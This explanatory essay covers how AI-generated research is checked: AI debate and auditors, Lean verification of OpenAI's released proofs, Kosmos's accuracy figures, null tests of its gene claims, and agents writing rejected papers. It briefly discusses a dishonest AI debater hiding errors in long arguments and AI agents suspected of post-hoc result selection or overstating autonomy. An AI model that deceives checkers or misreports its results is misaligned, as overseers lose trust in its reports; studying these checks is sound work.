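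Even a well-run debate can miss an error that neither side can find. If both debaters are copies of a model that doesn't check when people joined the mentoring programme, neither will mention July. A dishonest debater can also build an argument so long that its opponent can detect a mistake but can't locate it. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate meant to prevent this, but their support for it is a mathematical proof under certain assumptions, not an experiment. A debate may also just make the judge more cautious, as the two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' study mainly did.

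### What false objections cost

A checker who objects to everything will catch every error, so judging a checker also requires counting how often it objects to sound work. In the study of automated research, when the AI auditor had only the paper, it caught 47.0% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 44.3% of the sound ones. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 78.3% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound ones.

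Half of the projects in that test were faulty. Suppose that the auditor worked through 1,000 reports of which only 100 were faulty, with the same rates:

| What the auditor sees | Faulty reports flagged | Sound reports flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47 | 399 | 11% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78 | 270 | 22% |

With only the paper, a flagged report is hardly more likely to be faulty than any other. With the logs and code, nearly four in five flags are still wrong, but checking only the flagged reports saves work. If a person needs an hour to investigate each report, going through the 348 flagged ones takes about four and a half hours for each fault found, compared with ten hours for each fault if she goes through all 1,000. But she misses the 22 faulty reports that the auditor passed.

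Checkers can raise far more false objections when they have to say what the error is, not just whether there is one. Son and colleagues (2025) built a test called SPOT from published papers with errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the known errors, and only 6% of its objections matched one of them. Some of the others may have been valid complaints that nobody had recorded, and newer models probably do better. Still, an author who can expect only about one in 16 objections to be right may soon stop reading them.

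Asking for harsher criticism makes this worse. In Balani and Panda's study, it led the model to dismiss a real effect almost every time. Instead, a reader can ask for objections she can test. "The sample may be biased" could apply to nearly any study, while "Count the people who left before July" takes a few minutes and has a definite answer. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about newly released proofs, and it called at least one major result "a serious hallucination". A mathematician can do little with that verdict unless the model also identifies a line of the proof to check.

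### Opponents who agree on a test

The strongest critic of a theory is often someone who has published the opposite view. Ordinary disputes between such people can last for decades because each side runs its own experiments and explains away the other's. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents design a test together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. This makes it embarrassing for either side to claim later that the test was unfair.

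The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. Erez's experiments had found that they do, while Latham's had found that assigned goals worked just as well. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they listed the differences between their methods and designed four experiments to test them. Their joint paper, *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (1988), traced most of the disagreement to how the experimenters had assigned the goals. Latham's experimenters had given people a reason for the goal, while Erez's had curtly told them what to achieve. Assigned goals worked about as well as goals people had helped to set when they came with a reason, and worse when they didn't.

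Both findings would appear again if someone repeated the original experiments, so neither was noise. But each researcher had drawn too general a conclusion from one way of giving instructions. A reader who saw only one side's results would have had little reason to suspect this.

The method works only if the opponents are willing to work together and an experiment can settle their disagreement. It also can't expose an assumption that both sides share, just as two similar checkers miss the same errors. Locke was a leading proponent of the theory that goals improve performance, so nobody in the group had much reason to doubt that they do.

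### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can sometimes avoid relying on a checker's judgement. According to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express, Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took hundreds of pages and extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the journal's referees could not certify the whole proof, and Hales turned to computer checking.

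Lean, the programming language researchers had used to check GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's solutions, works this way. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement in which every term has an exact definition, then writes the proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems, and it doesn't become less reliable as the proof gets longer.

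On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by a model it had not made public. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs". In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%.

Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and corrected 14 others. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*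 (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, a faithful Lean version of the faulty argument would have failed at the wrong sign.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority, which have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

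Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Leech and colleagues report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. The failures don't affect a result with a sound Lean proof, because the proof is valid however many other attempts failed. This is a big advantage over a p-value, which loses its meaning if the researcher hides her other attempts.

When results have no Lean proof, a model that rarely writes a convincing wrong proof can still be wrong in a large share of the solutions it claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a wrong proof that looks right for 2% of the other 3,700. Then 74 of its 374 claimed solutions, or about 20%, are wrong.

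### What the computer leaves to readers

A Lean proof certifies that a formal statement follows from certain assumptions. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes what still needs checking: which axioms the proof uses, whether it takes shortcuts, and whether the formal statement is the one the author meant. Software can list the axioms and search for shortcuts, such as a command that tells Lean to accept a step without proof. But a person has to compare the formal statement with the original, as with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's solutions.

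The comparison can be tricky because a formal definition may differ from ordinary usage. In Lean's standard library, dividing by zero gives zero. A proof that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0 is therefore valid in Lean, although a mathematician would call the claim false under the usual definition of division.

Reading the statement is still much less work than reading the proof. In the release noze describes, a reader checks twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. They were less worried about one of the most important results, on the Riemann zeta function and the spacing of prime numbers. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the library's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

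Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. An AI usually translates the written argument into Lean, and it can replace a step that fails with a different one that works. In September, OpenAI announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, but a different one from the written proof. OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, someone who only wants to know whether the result is true can rely on the Lean version, provided its statement is right, but anyone who wants to reuse the written method still has to check it by hand.

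Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because mathematical prose can be ambiguous. Their theorem rules out a program that translates every text correctly, but a mathematician may still be able to check a particular translation.

Lean also can't check whether a theorem is interesting. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* describes a proof about the limits of computer circuits from an OpenAI project that used Lean. The proof also settled a harder problem than the one the model had been given. Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed this only after OpenAI had published the proof.

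## What happens when AI-generated discoveries are checked?

Lean can't check a claim about mice or cancer patients. Researchers have to test such claims against data, and the result depends heavily on what they compare each claim with.

### How Kosmos works

Kosmos is an AI scientist that the company Edison Scientific announced in November 2025. A user gives it a dataset and a broad goal, such as finding out why cooling protects a mouse's brain from injury. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe how the system then works for up to 12 hours:

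1. It starts up to ten tasks at once. Some agents write and run analysis code, and others search the scientific literature.
2. It adds summaries of their results to a shared record, which the developers call a world model.
3. It uses this record to choose the next tasks, and repeats the cycle.
4. At the end it writes three or four reports, in which every statement links to the code or publication behind it.

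The links give a checker much of what the AI auditor needed to find faults in automated research. But an average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks. If each made one test at the 5% level and there were no real effects, about eight would be statistically significant by chance. In *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) warn that the system often pursues "statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings", and that longer runs make this more likely.

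### What 79.4% accuracy means

Kosmos's developers took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists to judge them without seeing its code or the publications it cited. The scientists found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | What the scientist did | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Redid the analysis | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
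| Literature | Looked for support in published work | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether the conclusion followed from the report | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

An interpretation can be wrong even when the figures behind it are right. In one report, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of a class of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in similar mice kept warm. Kosmos concluded that cooling changes membrane make-up in a way that could help protect the brain. The scientist objected that such a small difference might have no effect, and that untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%.

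The scientists who judged interpretations were told to assume that the underlying facts were correct, so the 57.9% accuracy rate covers only the step from facts to interpretation. If an interpretation rests on one data statement, and the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%. This is hard to see from the overall accuracy of 79%, which also depends on the mix of statements. Adding 100 routine data statements of the usual accuracy would raise it to 82% without making any conclusion more reliable. The scientists judged only 19 interpretations, so the true accuracy of interpretations could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

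The developers call the three reports they chose "representative" but give no rule for choosing them, so readers can't tell how well the figures apply to other reports. The paper describes the evaluators as independent, but it also credits several co-authors with evaluating Kosmos's output and doesn't say whether those co-authors judged any of these statements.

The developers also point out that Kosmos reproduced three findings that human scientists had already made. In the study of cooled mice, its estimates for the 15 main chemical changes matched the scientists' almost perfectly. But both had analysed the same measurements, so they would have agreed just as well if the differences between the mice had been due to chance.

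A finding about ageing brain cells had a better test. The developers looked for the same pattern in another research group's mice and found a weaker version of it. They attribute the weaker result to a different laboratory method, but selection could also have inflated the first estimate. They ran the check with Edison's own analysis agent, so it may have some of the same weaknesses as Kosmos.

### Three claims against random genes

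In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three Kosmos claims about radiation biology, independently of the company. They rebuilt a simple version of each analysis and repeated it thousands of times with randomly chosen genes. Like the shuffled labels on the tomato plants, this null test shows how often a meaningless choice does as well as the one being tested.

| What Kosmos claimed | Data | Result | Random choices that did as well |
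|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells activate p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns certain genes down | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns other genes up | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
| A 12-gene signature predicts when prostate cancer returns | 248 patients | Concordance index 0.613 | 1.66% |

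Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as one well-supported discovery, the 12-gene signature as plausible but uncertain, and the p53 claim as false. This tally leaves out OGT, which Kosmos had proposed together with CDO1 and which failed. If OGT is counted separately, two of the four predictions did no better than random genes would.

The p53 claim may be true, but four cell lines are too few to give it much support. They can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in 12. Kosmos was wrong to present the claim as a finding.

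The support for CDO1 is weaker than it looks. Only 39 of 10,000 random genes had a correlation as strong as CDO1's, which is good evidence if Kosmos picked CDO1 for biological reasons before looking at its correlation. But if Kosmos found CDO1 by searching the same data for strong correlations, the fair comparison is with the strongest correlation that an equally wide search finds in shuffled data. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's datasets. A test on new cell lines would avoid the problem.

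### How one signature can look both special and ordinary

Each patient's score on the 12-gene signature is the average activity of those genes in the tumour. Nusrat and Nusrat measured the signature's performance in two ways.

The concordance index is the share of patient pairs in which the patient with the higher score relapsed sooner. The signature's 0.613 is modest, since guessing gives 0.5, but few random signatures matched it.

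Each extra point of score was associated with a relapse rate 2.46 times as high, a figure called the hazard ratio. A standard test against a ratio of 1, meaning no association, gave p = 0.007. But 37% of the random signatures had a hazard ratio at least as far from 1 on a logarithmic scale, so by this measure the signature looked ordinary.

The two measures can disagree because the concordance index depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the hazard ratio also depends on their scale. If we halve every patient's score, the concordance index doesn't change. But a one-point difference now represents what used to be a two-point difference, so the hazard ratio per point is squared, from 2.46 to about 6. A random signature whose scores all lie close together can therefore have a large hazard ratio per point even if it ranks patients badly.

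Nusrat and Nusrat describe the score as a plain average and mention no rescaling, so a difference in spread between the signatures' scores is a likely reason for the disagreement. Dividing each signature's scores by their standard deviation would have made the hazard ratios comparable. The concordance result deserves more weight for now, but it should be confirmed in new patients because Kosmos had access to these patients' outcomes.

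The p-value of 0.007 comes from a test of whether the score is related to relapse at all. Many sets of genes are related to relapse because they reflect how fast a tumour's cells are dividing, so the small p-value doesn't show that these 12 genes are special.

### Good engineering, rejected research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can produce research that experts consider worth publishing. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model expects. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

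Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and paid computing time for each question. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Humans helped only with matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers and rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

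The agents' logs showed five recurring failures:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what good research requires | Rejecting ideas after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | Adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiment |
| Not backing out of dead ends | Ruling out six approaches in 14 hours, then never trying a new one in the remaining 110 |
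| Poor sense of time and money | Finishing with more than half of the model budget unspent |
| Forgetting instructions | Exceeding the nine-page limit in both papers |

Seven of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick or p-hack. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story, though one reviewer thought the results reflected choices made after the fact. The agents mostly erred by treating weak experiments as proof that an idea didn't work. If each experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that tests three sound ideas this way has a 34% chance of dropping all three.

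The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were poor, so this doesn't show whether it could have recognized a good one.

The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. The core team discloses that some of its members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures. The graders judged whether the papers deserved publication, so a rejection doesn't mean that every result in a paper was false.

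### Who discovered the enzyme system?

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent found a row of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for such an enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used method of gene editing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic said its researchers had only given the initial instructions and done the laboratory work.

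Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper about the system. He had also told Claude about his analysis of a 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents later used. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

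In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he cannot prove that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

Both sides agree that the repeats exist, and anyone can look for them in the DNA, but they dispute who made the discovery. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that small RNA molecules from the repeats appeared both in the 2022 data and in Anthropic's test with *E. coli* bacteria. Nobody has shown what the system does, whether the enzyme is active or whether it could edit genes.

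Whether the system was new depends on what counts as new. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) says that researchers had described the enzyme, but not the repeats, in 2021. Mestre's group knew about the repeats but hadn't published them. Seth Shipman, an outside bioengineer, told reporters that many people in the field knew of these systems.

It is unclear whether Claude found the system without help. According to Infobae, Anthropic gave seven of its models the DNA sequences, and the four most capable noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the DNA was in the prompt itself. A model therefore probably doesn't need Mestre's notes to notice the repeats once it has the right stretch of DNA. The test doesn't show how the agents came to examine that stretch out of thousands of candidates. An outsider could investigate this with the full prompts, the agents'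 logs and a search of the training data for Mestre's drafts.

If Claude drew on Mestre's work, the agreement between the two groups is also much weaker evidence.

### Checks in order of cost

These cases suggest a rough order for checking an AI-generated finding, starting with the cheapest steps:

1. **Read the conclusion separately from the figures.** This exposed the weak claim about membrane fats.
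2. **Count the independent cases.** With four cell lines, even a perfect result would have meant little.
3. **Ask a specialist whether the result is already known.** A literature search would have missed Mestre's unpublished work, but Shipman knew of it.
4. **Recalculate the main result from the raw data.** One of Kosmos's evaluators found that it had apparently mixed up the values for some mice, which made a weak correlation look strong.
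5. **Run a null test on the whole search.** Random genes test only the final choice. At the launch price of $200 a run, someone could give Kosmos ten shuffled datasets for $2,000 and count how many discoveries it reports.
6. **Test the exact claim on data the AI has never had.** The CDO1 claim and the 12-gene signature both still need this.
7. **Do a new experiment.** Only laboratory work can show what Anthropic's enzyme system does.

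The order of the checks matters because some take much longer than others. Suppose an AI produces 100 claims, a ten-minute check eliminates half of them, and a laboratory test takes a month. Checking all 100 first takes about 17 hours and saves 50 months of laboratory work. Some of the eliminated claims may still be true. The p53 claim, for example, failed for lack of data, and a researcher with 40 cell lines could test it fairly.
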